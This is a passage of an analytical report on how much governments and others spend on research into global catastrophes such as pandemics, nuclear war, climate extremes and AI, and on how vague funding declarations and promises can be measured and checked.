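About 65 per cent of the agencies' estimated five-year need is for emerging infectious diseases and for products that work against several threats. If actual spending were split the same way, these two categories would receive around $4.4 billion of the $6.7 billion for 2025. That is a generous estimate of pandemic spending, because the products for several threats include burn treatments and blood products.

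A still broader count would include NIAID's whole budget, because nobody knows which basic immunology research will matter in the next pandemic. But it would also count a trial that fed peanut products to infants to prevent allergies. Other governments fund countermeasures too, partly through joint bodies such as the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations and the Pandemic Fund, so the American sums are a minimum for world spending.

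### Nuclear war

Governments spend heavily on nuclear weapons but very little on studying how a nuclear war would affect the planet. The main recent American study is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Congress ordered it in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains US warheads, paid for it. The committee reviewed existing research and ran no models of its own, and its task did not cover radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for other scientists to model: wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and a single detonation.

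The committee found that the uncertainty grows at each step from the explosion to its effect on harvests. Researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, or how much of that soot would rise into the stratosphere. The National Academies recommended that NNSA bring experts together to write better scenarios and coordinate the mapping of flammable material in cities. They also asked US agencies to support projects that compare climate models. These research plans are useful, but the recommendations did not come with funding.

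The United Nations has set up a panel of 21 scientists to examine the same subject, including fallout, and to report in 2027. The United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) puts the extra cost at $61,400 for 2025, $109,800 for 2026 and $128,900 for 2027, or $300,100 in all. The 2025 money is for videoconferencing, webcasts and the chair's travel, and most of the 2027 money is for issuing a 40,000-word report in six languages. Under the resolution, the panel is to commission studies, including modelling where appropriate, but none of this money would pay for them. Among the main nuclear powers, France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution, the United States abstained and China voted in favour, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*.

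In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $3 million for work led by the climate scientist Alan Robock, according to Rutgers' *Environmental and Human Impacts of Nuclear War* (2020). That single private grant was ten times the UN panel's three-year budget. At its 2026 funding rate, NNSA spends the equivalent of the panel's whole budget in about six minutes. NNSA received $25.4 billion for 2026 and requested $32.8 billion for 2027, of which $27.4 billion was for the warhead stockpile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

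Some of NNSA's work could count as research on preventing a catastrophe. Its nonproliferation programme had $766 million for research and development in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The money pays for technology such as sensors that detect nuclear tests. The research might make a nuclear war less likely, but it does not show how many people would starve after one.

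The source of the money may also influence the findings. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. The weapons laboratories have far more resources, and Ross says they do not collaborate with the civilian teams. The weapons laboratories also have an interest in the answer, because if the smoke from a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests, there is less reason to threaten such a strike or to build some of the weapons they design.

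A split along these lines is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show which side is right. Ross accepts that the uncertainties are real but considers neither side's approach politically neutral. The model comparisons the National Academies recommend would be a better test than arguing about motives, if both groups took part and used the same scenarios.

### Extreme climate change and large eruptions

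Governments spend billions of dollars a year on climate science, but most of this research isn't specifically about the worst outcomes. It can still greatly change estimates of those outcomes. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* gives the example of climate sensitivity, how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. For about 40 years the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C. In its latest assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C. Ord thinks this lowers the existential risk, because much of the danger came from the chance that the climate was even more sensitive than the old range suggested.

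Scientists achieved this through ordinary climate research, which a count based on the funder's purpose would mostly exclude. Including all climate science would overstate the total, since much of it concerns regional rainfall, sea level and other matters well short of a global catastrophe. The IPCC's budget doesn't measure research spending either, because the panel reviews research and does not commission it. Governments had also paid in only 19 per cent of the panel's approved 2026 budget by the time of that year's Bonn climate meetings, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency.

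Spending on large volcanic eruptions is also hard to isolate, because geological surveys usually study them with the same staff and instruments that they use to monitor ordinary volcanoes. Estimating it requires counting project by project. Spending on climate intervention, which includes proposals to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, is easier to identify. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme on it worth about £57 million over several years. Whether this counts as research on catastrophe depends on whether the funder wants it as insurance against extreme warming or as another way to limit moderate warming.

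### Centres that study the end of the world

Germany's federal research ministry funds the Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies (CAPAS), which opened at Heidelberg University in 2021. The ministry provided about €9 million for the first four years (Heidelberg University, *Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies*, 2021) and in 2025 approved about €7.6 million for another four (Heidelberg University, *Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies*, 2025). Average annual funding fell from roughly €2.3 million to €1.9 million.

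Despite its name, CAPAS is a doubtful case. Its scholars study how people imagine the end of the world and what happened to societies whose worlds have already ended. Since 2025 its central theme has been "apocalyptic experience", which CAPAS says includes the experiences of small groups and individuals as well as global endings. Studies of past collapses could help people plan for recovery, but much of this work is cultural history and does not try to reduce a risk.

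The grant is also weak evidence that the German government has taken an interest in extinction. CAPAS is one of a series of humanities centres named after Käte Hamburger. Another, at Würzburg, studies messiahs and is getting about €7.7 million from the ministry for its first four years, according to the German science news service idw, so CAPAS seems to have received the usual rate for these centres.

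### How much the total moves

The table gives recent figures for programmes that might count. The figures cover different years and several overlap, so adding them up would not give a meaningful total.

| Risk | Country or body, and year | Sum | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and biological weapons | United States, NIH countermeasure research, 2025 | $2.85 billion | Also covers chemical and radiation threats; an overestimate, according to NIH |
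| Pandemics and biological weapons | United States, BARDA, 2026 | $2.21 billion | Late development, manufacturing and first purchases; includes $10 million for Disease X |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | United States, national stockpile, 2026 | $1.0 billion | Purchases and storage, not research |
| Infectious and immune disease in general | United States, NIAID, 2026 | $6.5 billion | Includes most of the NIH countermeasure research |
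| Nuclear war | United Nations panel, 2025 to 2027 | $0.3 million in all | Meetings, travel and documents |
| Nuclear war | United States, nonproliferation research, 2024 | $766 million | Prevention and detection, not the effects of a war |
| Climate intervention | United Kingdom, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | About £57 million over several years | Research on ways to cool the planet |
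| End of the world in general | Germany, CAPAS, 2025 to 2029 | €7.6 million over four years | Mostly humanities research |

If we leave climate aside and count only programmes with a worldwide catastrophe in their name or mandate, the total is about $12 million, which covers Disease X, the UN panel and one year of CAPAS. Adding NIH's countermeasure research brings the total to $2.9 billion, then adding the rest of BARDA's money brings it to $5.1 billion, and nuclear nonproliferation research to $5.8 billion. Replacing NIH's countermeasure research with all of NIAID gives about $9.5 billion, nearly 800 times the first figure. Climate science would add billions more.

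None of these totals includes asteroid searches or the British and American AI institutes, which have their own budgets. The smallest total is certainly too low, because it excludes spending on a new influenza vaccine, which is relevant to pandemics. The largest is too high for research on catastrophe, because it includes a lot of ordinary medicine. The most defensible figure for the United States is a few billion dollars, most of it for biodefence, though what to count is a matter of judgement.

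World product is now around $120 trillion, so Ord's 0.001 per cent would be $1.2 billion. The loosest total is about eight times that, but still less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of world product. Spending by other countries would raise the total, but uncounted spending would have to be enormous to bring it near Ord's target of 1 per cent.

### Why some risks get far more than others

American biodefence has a chain of agencies, from NIH to the stockpile, whose job is to turn research into products. By March 2026 BARDA's support had led to 110 approvals, licences and clearances from the Food and Drug Administration, which officials can cite when they ask Congress for more money. The law also requires them to send Congress a five-year budget plan every year. Research on the climatic effects of nuclear war has had no comparable set of agencies. According to Ross, the Defense Department's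 assessments covered only immediate effects that matter in military operations, such as blast and local fallout.

Disasters also raise spending, though less reliably than people expect. Congress created Project BioShield in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001. Biosecurity specialists expected Covid-19 to bring a surge of spending on future pandemics, followed by neglect. Ord says the surge never came and that spending was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. NIAID's regular budget fits that account, rising from $6.3 billion in 2022 to $6.6 billion in 2023 and then staying the same for two years, which is a cut after inflation. Emergency funding for Covid-19 itself was much larger, so a disaster may bring in a lot of money for the current crisis without a lasting increase in spending on future ones.

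Fear of nuclear war has had a similar effect. American and international agencies funded large studies of nuclear winter in the 1980s, but interest faded for nearly two decades after the Cold War. Private donors have not reliably replaced government funding. According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation provided about 45 per cent of funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction before it withdrew from the field.

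Military use also attracts money, even within civilian health programmes. BARDA's work on an anthrax vaccine aims partly to get it approved for use before exposure, which would also give the armed forces another way to protect troops. American biodefence has had dedicated agencies, a recent attack and a military use, so we cannot tell from its budget which of these attracts the most money.

The NNSA is well funded and research on nuclear war has an obvious military use, yet research on the war's climatic effects has remained small, probably because it does little to help the agency maintain warheads. Agencies seem to fund research that helps them do the job they already have. Few have the job of preventing human extinction, and the German centre that studies the end of the world is funded through a humanities programme.

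## What do declarations promise, and what can "significant resources" mean?

On 30 and 31 May 2024, philosophers, bioethicists and other academics met in Budva, Montenegro, to discuss threats to human survival. They ended by urging governments, especially those of affluent countries, to invest "significant resources" in finding the best ways to reduce the risk of human extinction. They did not define "significant". The phrase could mean $200 million a year worldwide on a modest reading, or $1.2 trillion a year on an ambitious one.

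### Two texts from Budva

The appeal began as the last session was closing. Singer wrote in the Oman Observer that some participants wanted to get the attention of governments and the public because the issues were so serious and so neglected. They discussed broadly what a statement should say and nominated a small group, including Singer, to draft it. The drafters urged governments to work together on existential risks and complained that governments were not treating them as seriously or urgently as they deserved.

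Singer, Rakić and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters*, admit that the statement gives no indication of what "significant" means. They also misprint the conference's date as May 2025. The Center for the Study of Bioethics in Belgrade, which organised it with The Hastings Center and Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, gives the year as 2024. Montenegro's health minister, the Australian ambassador and a British diplomat attended the opening ceremony, but their attendance did not commit their governments to anything the academics wrote afterwards.

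Five months later, governments met in Budva to discuss disasters such as earthquakes and extreme weather. Ministers and officials from 55 countries took part, and the governments endorsed a political declaration. According to the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, UNDRR (2024), the declaration commits governments to join up their work on disasters and climate change, involve all parts of society, improve early warning systems, and work on "enhancing disaster and climate risk financing".

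UNDRR explains that the financing commitment means giving priority to resilient and green infrastructure, but mentions no sum, starting level or deadline. The early warning commitment has a 2027 deadline because the governments adopted an existing UN goal of protecting everyone on Earth by then. In *Outcomes of the 2024 Europe and Central Asia Regional Platform for DRR* (2024), UNDRR describes the declaration as "reaffirming the political will" of the states involved, which suggests that not much of it was new.

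In one Budva text, academics asked other people to spend money, while in the other, governments made a commitment about their own conduct. The governments' declaration has no legal force, but it gives their citizens grounds for complaint if nothing happens. However, it is not about extinction, and "enhancing" finance is so loose a term that one extra loan for a flood wall could satisfy it. UNDRR reports that the Windhoek Declaration, from Africa, calls on states to increase their budget allocations. This is only a call, but anyone with a copy of a state's budget can check whether its allocations have increased.

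### What governments have written about paying for research

Governments have come closest to promising research on a possible extinction risk in their joint texts on AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable ("frontier") AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved "to support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", but support could mean a grant or just sending an official to a meeting. The governments also resolved to continue research on the subject, without saying who would pay for it.

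At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten of those countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They supported one another's "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes and research programmes. A government can support efforts that already exist without spending more. The leaders used even weaker language in an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), describing a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and saying that steps towards common scientific understanding "may include" setting up shared technical resources. In its press release, the UK government presented this ambition as a commitment, announcing that the agreement "has committed nations to work together to launch" the network.

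Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative met the next day. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised governments' role in prioritising "financial investment, R&D, and workforce development for AI innovation", but they did not mention money for safety. They acknowledged a need to advance the science of AI safety and planned to share good practice and test data. Before the next summit, in France, they also hoped to have proposals on the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks.

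In Seoul, but outside the joint texts, the UK's AI Safety Institute and its partners announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", which looks beyond the risks of individual models, according to techUK (2024), a British trade association. They specified who would pay, how much and for what, and they did not need any other country to agree.

The United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, describes the danger more bluntly. Near the beginning, it says that humanity faces "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". A Declaration on Future Generations is annexed to it. Campaigners can now point out that heads of government have acknowledged existential risk in writing, but neither document specifies an amount of funding for research on extinction.

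Later AI summits moved away from catastrophic risk. The Paris statement of February 2025 was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. At the New Delhi summit a year later, participants organised their cooperation around seven "chakras", or pillars (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). These include trustworthy AI, energy efficiency and economic growth, but none is specifically about catastrophe.

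The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 in total. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the declaration, though participants highlighted some voluntary initiatives, including one to pool AI research capabilities internationally.

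### The call for a third of AI research budgets

People outside government have been more willing to name a figure. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into safety and ethical use. TIME reported that this first version came from 24 AI experts, including Hinton and Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award in computing. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

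Asking for a share avoids arguments about past spending. A research council that spends £90 million a year on AI would owe at least £30 million to safety, whatever it had spent before, and if its AI budget doubled, so would that minimum. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. If money is divided in roughly the same way, safety's share would have to rise 11- to 33-fold to reach a third.

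The fraction is inexact because each funder decides what belongs in its AI research budget. A funder could count a hospital trial of software that reads scans as medical research instead of AI research, which would shrink the AI budget and therefore the required third. Bengio and colleagues also describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is true only if much of the other two-thirds is spent on something other than making AI more capable.

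The purpose is broad too. Their list of research problems includes human oversight, understanding how models work internally, and tests for dangerous abilities, all of which bear on loss of control. But it also includes reducing bias and accounting for different populations' values. A funder could meet the one-third target by studying biased recruitment software and do nothing about extinction. This breadth is reasonable for authors who think that present and future harms have similar causes, but it makes the target a poor measure of spending on extinction risk.

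Bengio and colleagues also stop giving numbers when they discuss the public bodies that would oversee AI. They write that these bodies will need "far greater funding and talent" than almost any current policy would give them.

### Seven questions for a funding phrase

The weak points in these texts suggest seven questions to ask of any sentence about future funding.

1. Who pays? A ministry or a research council can pay. "Governments" can't until somebody divides the bill.
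2. How strong is the verb? "Will provide" is stronger than "resolve to support", which is stronger than "intend". Someone who "calls on" others promises nothing.
3. How much? The answer may be a sum or a share. If it is a sum, it should be clear whether the money is for one year or several.
4. Above what baseline? An extra £10 million is an increase only if the earlier spending continues.
5. For what? The purpose should be narrow enough for an official to turn down a project that doesn't fit.
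6. By when? A promise without a date can always come true later.
7. Who reports? Somebody has to publish what the government actually spent.

This invented sentence answers all seven questions: "From April 2027 to March 2030 the science ministry will spend £20 million a year on research into nuclear winter, on top of the £2 million a year it spends now, and will publish its actual spending every July." A finance ministry would contest every clause.

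The table scores four texts on the questions. A clear answer gets 2 points, a partial answer 1 and no answer 0. For the verb, a promise to provide money gets 2, a weaker commitment by the signatories gets 1, and a request to someone else gets 0.

| Question | Montenegro appeal, as Singer and colleagues describe it | Budva disaster declaration, as UNDRR describes it | Bletchley Declaration | One-third call by Bengio and colleagues |
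|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | 1: affluent governments | 1: the governments taking part | 1: the signatories together | 1: large companies and public funders |
| How strong is the verb? | 0: "calls on" | 1: "committed to enhancing" | 1: "resolve to support" | 0: "call on" |
| How much? | 0: "significant resources" | 0: no sum | 0: no sum | 2: at least a third |
| Above what baseline? | 1: cites Ord's estimate of present spending | 0: none | 0: none | 1: a share of a budget that each funder defines |
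| For what? | 2: finding ways to reduce extinction risk | 1: mainly resilient infrastructure | 2: research on frontier AI safety | 1: safety, but also ethical use |
| By when? | 0: no date | 0: no date for finance | 0: no date | 0: no date |
| Who reports? | 0: nobody | 1: a regional meeting reviews a wider plan every three years | 0: nobody | 0: nobody |
| Total out of 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Another reader could score several rows a point higher or lower, so the small difference in the totals means little. The row for the amount matters more, because only academics gave a figure, and unlike the governments, they have no public budget to spend. Clear answers to the other questions can't make up for a missing amount, since an official who knows exactly what the money is for still can't budget without one.

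### "Significant resources" in dollars

A cautious government could read the appeal as a request to double present spending. Ord has proposed raising it at least a hundredfold, with a longer-term aim of 1 per cent of world product. The doubling and the hundredfold rise both depend on what is spent now, so the table below uses both of Ord's figures for yearly world spending, a rough estimate of $100 million and an upper limit of $850 million.

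World GDP is now about $120 trillion, and US GDP is about $31 trillion. If countries split the cost in proportion to GDP, the United States would pay about 26 per cent.

| Reading of "significant resources" | World, per year | United States, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Double, from $100 million | $200 million | $52 million |
| Double, from $850 million | $1.7 billion | $440 million |
| A hundred times $100 million | $10 billion | $2.6 billion |
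| A hundred times $850 million | $85 billion | $22 billion |
| 1 per cent of product | $1.2 trillion | $310 billion |

The highest reading is 6,000 times the lowest. The baseline can matter as much as the multiplier. The loosest count of present spending in the previous section came to about $9.5 billion a year, nearly all of it American. Doubling that gives $19 billion, more than a hundredfold rise from $100 million. Multiplying the $9.5 billion by a hundred gives $950 billion, not far short of Ord's 1 per cent.

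A government could claim a hundredfold rise in funding by measuring the starting point narrowly and the result broadly. The American share of such a rise from the lower baseline is $2.6 billion a year. The National Institutes of Health already reported about $2.85 billion for research on medical countermeasures in 2025. By counting that research, an American official could announce that the country had delivered its whole share without giving researchers any more money.

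The amount each country would pay also depends on how the total is divided. The declaration drafted in Montenegro addressed affluent countries in particular, and those countries produce about 60 per cent of the world's output. If they alone raised 1 per cent of world product, each would pay about 1.7 per cent of its own product, and the American contribution would rise from $310 billion to roughly $520 billion.

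Singer and colleagues mention only one of these readings, Ord's 1 per cent, and write that "it would be hard to argue that it is too much". That figure is too high for what the appeal asks for, which is money to find the best ways of reducing the risk. This is mostly research, whereas Ord was talking about everything people might do to reduce the risk, including building and maintaining things. The world spends about 2 per cent of its product on research and development of every kind, so 1 per cent for research on extinction would be half as much as all of that.

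A target of 1 per cent is harder to dismiss if it covers all spending on risk reduction. It would cost each American about $9,400 over ten years. Shulman and Thornley put the average American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe in that time at about 1 per cent. At their lower value of $7 million for each expected death prevented, and with no discount for delay, the worldwide effort would have to remove about an eighth of that risk for the benefit to Americans to equal what they pay. That is quite possible with $1.2 trillion a year, but nobody has shown it, and one could easily argue that governments should see what the first $50 billion achieves before they commit to the rest.

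For research alone, the evidence fits the middle of the table better than either end. Funding every area of AI safety in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about half a billion dollars a year. Research on nuclear winter and on how society recovers from a collapse has received so little money that tens of millions of dollars a year would transform it. Some problems in AI and biology need much larger programmes. A few billion dollars a year worldwide, on top of existing biodefence spending, therefore seems a fair reading of "significant". The drafters may have meant ten times more or less, and a government that wanted to do less could easily defend its own reading.

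### The 0.7 per cent target for aid

Foreign aid has the longest history of funding targets set as a fixed share of the economy rather than simply as "more" money. In October 1970 the UN General Assembly resolved that each economically advanced country would "exert its best efforts" to give at least 0.7 per cent of its national product in aid by the middle of the decade. Donors now measure the share against gross national income, the total that a country's residents and companies earn at home and abroad.

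The target would have meant little without an agreed definition of aid. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments, wrote one in 1969 and tightened it in 1972. Aid must come from official sources, aim mainly at the development and welfare of poorer countries, and be a grant or a loan on easy terms. Donors report their figures every year and the OECD publishes them, so anyone can see that in 2024 Norway gave 1.02 per cent of its income and the committee's members together gave 0.33 per cent.

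A fixed share has other advantages. It grows with the economy, so inflation doesn't erode it, and nobody has to agree on how much a country used to give. Campaigners can also ask a parliament to vote on it. The United Kingdom, for example, reached 0.7 per cent in 2013 and wrote the target into law in 2015.

Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target in 2024, nearly fifty years after the original deadline, and the United States never accepted it. If British ministers miss the target, the law requires them only to explain why to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5 per cent of national income in 2021 and said in 2025 that it would cut it further, to 0.3 per cent by 2027.

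The definition of aid also lets governments count much of what they spend at home on refugees during the first year after arrival. This spending made up more than a quarter of British aid in 2023. It is a decent use of money, but it lets a donor maintain its aid percentage while sending less abroad.

The aid target does well on nearly all of the seven questions. It specifies a payer, an amount, a purpose, a date and a reporting body. Its weak point is the phrase "best efforts", which leaves each government to judge its own. Even so, donors as a group are giving less than half of the target amount. The exact wording made this shortfall visible and probably embarrassed a few governments into giving more, but it could not replace political support, which the Scandinavian countries had and most others lacked.

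Ord's 1 per cent target doesn't define what counts towards it, so a government that accepted it could spend years arguing about what to include. A large fixed share would also commit the money before anyone had found good uses for it, which is a bigger danger in a small research field than in aid. Governments could adopt a definition and yearly reports like the aid committee's at very little cost, without agreeing on a target.

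### Is vague wording a mistake?

Declarations are easier to sign when their wording is vague. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It was meant to "open up discussion" and to publicise how many experts took the danger seriously. The heads of the three leading AI companies signed it. They would have been much less likely to sign a statement that asked each company for a third of its research budget.

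The same applies to governments. China and the United States both joined the Bletchley Declaration, and a demand for money would have given either of them an easy reason to stay away. The participants in Montenegro agreed to write their appeal when the conference was nearly over, and any figure would have started an argument between people who disagree about how large the risks are. Omitting a figure was also honest in a way, since no one knows the right sum.

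A loosely worded declaration can also set an agenda. The governments at Bletchley agreed to meet again, and when leaders met in Seoul, they welcomed several new public institutes for AI safety. It is hard to tell how much the declaration contributed to this. Britain launched its institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and paid for it from its own budget, and it might well have done so without a joint declaration.

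In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told world leaders that the knowledge and resources to deal with existential threats already exist, but that too many leaders lack the political will or the ability to act. If leaders lack will, a stirring appeal may be more useful than a costed one. But a minister persuaded by it will then have to ask the finance ministry for a specific sum, and the appeal provides no basis for deciding how much.

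Some critics wanted much more from governments than a specific amount of funding. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) made recommendations for the Bletchley summit and classed its possible results as insufficient, adequate or excellent. Even an adequate result required governments to acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of the most powerful AI systems. Governments did neither at Bletchley, so the result was insufficient on Miotti's scale. That is a harsh standard for a first meeting, and governments that insisted on it would probably not have agreed on a joint text.

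The later change in governments' focus is a better argument against vague wording. In 2023 they were writing about catastrophic harm from AI, and by 2026 they had organised a summit around subjects such as energy efficiency and economic growth. No government had to break a promise to make this change, because none had promised a sum for safety research in the joint texts. A later cut would have been news if each signatory at Bletchley had named even a small amount.

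The organisers of the Montenegro conference have the same difficulty. They held a second conference in Paris in June 2026, according to the Center for the Study of Bioethics, and had planned a report comparing the Paris conclusions with those from Budva, according to the Center's *About the Conference*. They can compare the risks people worried about in each year, but not whether affluent governments did what the appeal asked, because "significant resources" is not a measurable target.

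Vague wording is easiest to defend in a first text, when the aim is to get people to admit that there is a problem. By the second or third text, it mostly protects the signatories. Governments can do better without agreeing on a common figure. At Seoul, Britain signed joint texts that included no money for safety, but it also announced £8.5 million of its own. The host of a summit could ask every signatory to announce its own funding, and use the joint text only to settle what counts and who will collect the numbers. Countries that didn't want to pay could still sign, but everyone would see that they had announced nothing.

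## How can anyone check whether promised money was spent?

Outsiders can usually find out whether a government has put more money into a broad field such as health or energy research. A promise to fund research on extinction or global catastrophe is much harder to check, because official statistics don't list that research separately, so somebody has to go through the grants one by one. Even careful checkers can disagree widely about what to count. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance, and for 2020 the OECD counted $83 billion, while the charity Oxfam put the real value at less than $25 billion.

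### Official research statistics

Governments report their research budgets to the OECD using the Frascati Manual's definition of research. To count, a project must be novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, and other people must be able to use or reproduce the results. Designing a new test for whether an AI system hides its abilities would qualify, but routinely running that test on every new model probably wouldn't.

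Statisticians place each item of research funding under one of the 14 objectives in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. None of the objectives is for catastrophes, so research on them can be hard to classify. AI safety research doesn't clearly fit any objective, while a study of nuclear winter commissioned by a defence ministry could fit two. It could go under defence, or under exploration of the Earth, because the OECD wants civil research on subjects such as meteorology classified by subject even when a defence ministry pays.

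Even a search of every heading would miss some of the research. Universities receive general grants from education ministries, and by convention all the research this money funds goes under "general advancement of knowledge". A professor who studies the collapse of food supplies on an ordinary university salary therefore appears in the same category as a professor of medieval French.

The timing of a vote can also make identical programmes look different. If a parliament votes £50 million in one year for a five-year programme, the OECD's rules assign the whole sum to that year. If another parliament approves the same programme but votes £10 million each year, the statistics show £10 million in each of the five years. Anyone who compared only the first year would think one government was giving five times as much as the other.

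These statistics can cast doubt on a government's promise about catastrophic risk, but they can't confirm that it was kept. If a minister announces an extra £100 million for safety research and the total research budget doesn't rise, either other research has lost £100 million or the money was already in the budget under another name.

A research ministry could make this spending easier to check, at little cost, by adding a tag for global catastrophe to its own project records. The OECD asks for each project's main objective, but countries can record others in their own systems, so the ministry wouldn't have to wait for an international agreement. Officials would still disagree about which projects deserved the tag, but outsiders would have a list they could examine and challenge.

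### Why American AI research money is hard to trace

Even federal spending on AI research as a whole, a much larger subject than AI safety, is hard to add up. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that wants more federal spending on AI, tried to track the money over five years (SCSP, 2024). It found more than 200 federal AI research programmes across many agencies, but no standard, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress had authorised and appropriated for them. Congress also often passes budgets late and keeps agencies running on temporary funding, which makes it even harder to see what a particular programme received.

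SCSP therefore relied largely on the budgets that agencies had requested. It writes that the United States "spends roughly $3 billion" a year on AI research outside defence, against a target of $32 billion that a national commission had set three years earlier. Agencies can end up spending considerably more or less than they request. The gap between $3 billion and $32 billion is too large to be explained by such differences, but they could explain an apparent 20 per cent growth in safety research.

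A programme can also have several official sums at once. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised up to four microelectronics research centres at $25 million a year each, or $100 million a year for all four. The Department of Energy announced planned funding of $160 million over four years, or $40 million a year. A journalist could accurately report either annual figure, but neither shows what researchers received. SCSP's estimate of $2.4 billion a year for another programme, a proposed set of government AI models for science, came from conversations with staff at two national laboratories and from a bill that had not passed.

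These figures often combine safety research with other work. In its 2025 request, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for nearly twice as much for AI research, but that line covered AI work across the whole agency, including the US AI Safety Institute. Even the full increase would be a poor guide to the institute's own budget, which people have misreported since the institute became CAISI.

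### Counting grant by grant

Global health researchers have worked on the same problem since 2007. Impact Global Health, a non-profit research group, runs G-FINDER, an annual survey of funding for research on new products for diseases such as malaria, tuberculosis and leprosy that mainly affect poorer countries. Government agencies, charities, universities, companies and non-profit drug developers report to it. Because both funders and recipients take part, staff can match a funder's report of a grant with the recipient's report of the same grant. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest funders in the survey, also pays for it.

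The G-FINDER survey's narrow scope helps in checking whether promised money was spent. It covers work from basic research to studies of a product after approval, but leaves out research on health systems, routine disease surveillance and campaigning. A government that promised money for "global health" could spend it on any of these three excluded activities, and G-FINDER would not count it.

Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports total funding of $4.17 billion for 2023. This was a little under 4 per cent more than the previous year before adjusting for inflation, but less than 1 per cent lower after adjusting for it. Some organisations were new to the survey, and among those that reported in both years, funding fell by just under 2 per cent after inflation. All three comparisons are correct, and a minister defending a promise would probably cite the first. The third is the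 best test of whether funders gave more, because it removes the effects of inflation and new respondents.

Funding for neglected diseases fell by almost $97 million in 2024, the third fall in a row, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026). Total funding for global health research fell from $14.3 billion in 2021, when Covid-19 had pushed it up, to just over $8 billion in 2024.

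A survey like this can also show what individual governments gave. Anderson (2026), in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, used it to report that Britain gave non-profit drug development partnerships $40 million for neglected diseases in 2023 and raised that by 55 per cent in 2024. Germany's research ministry gave $4 million in 2023. It is now dividing €50 million among five partnerships over six years, an average of about €1.7 million a year each. In Berlin in 2026, Veronika von Messling, a senior official at the ministry, told the partnerships there had been an "underlying promise" that good ones would somehow find funding, and that she did not think funders could keep it. Nobody can audit a promise like that, but the survey will show if funding falls.

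G-FINDER is less useful for checking promises about pandemics. Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026) lists the emerging diseases in the data, which include Ebola, Nipah and coronaviruses but not influenza. A government could therefore double its spending on pandemic flu research without changing the total.

Pandemic PACT, a tracker based at Oxford, covers influenza. Its staff collect records of new awards from funders and their websites every month. By December 2025 they had 28,176 awards from 330 funders, worth at least $25.9 billion since the start of 2020, according to Furst, Antonio and colleagues (2026), in *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens*. The true total is higher, because funders published the amount for only 76 per cent of the awards. The tracker records commitments rather than spending, so if a university wins $5 million and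 later returns $1 million, or passes half to a partner abroad, the tracker still shows $5 million at the university.

About four-fifths of the known money went to coronaviruses. Unknown pathogens came next, with between $1.1 billion and $1.8 billion. The total is a range because some awards cover several groups of pathogens with no breakdown of the money. The lower figure excludes these awards, and the upper one counts each of them in full. Furst and colleagues therefore warn against adding the upper figures for different pathogens, which would count some of the money more than once.

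Over almost six years, the money for unknown pathogens averages roughly $190 million to $300 million a year. The strict count of American, German and United Nations programmes earlier in this report came to about $12 million a year for all catastrophes together. Pandemic PACT's figure is higher partly because it includes charities and many more countries. It is also based on a review of individual awards, so it includes relevant work in programmes whose names don't mention catastrophe.

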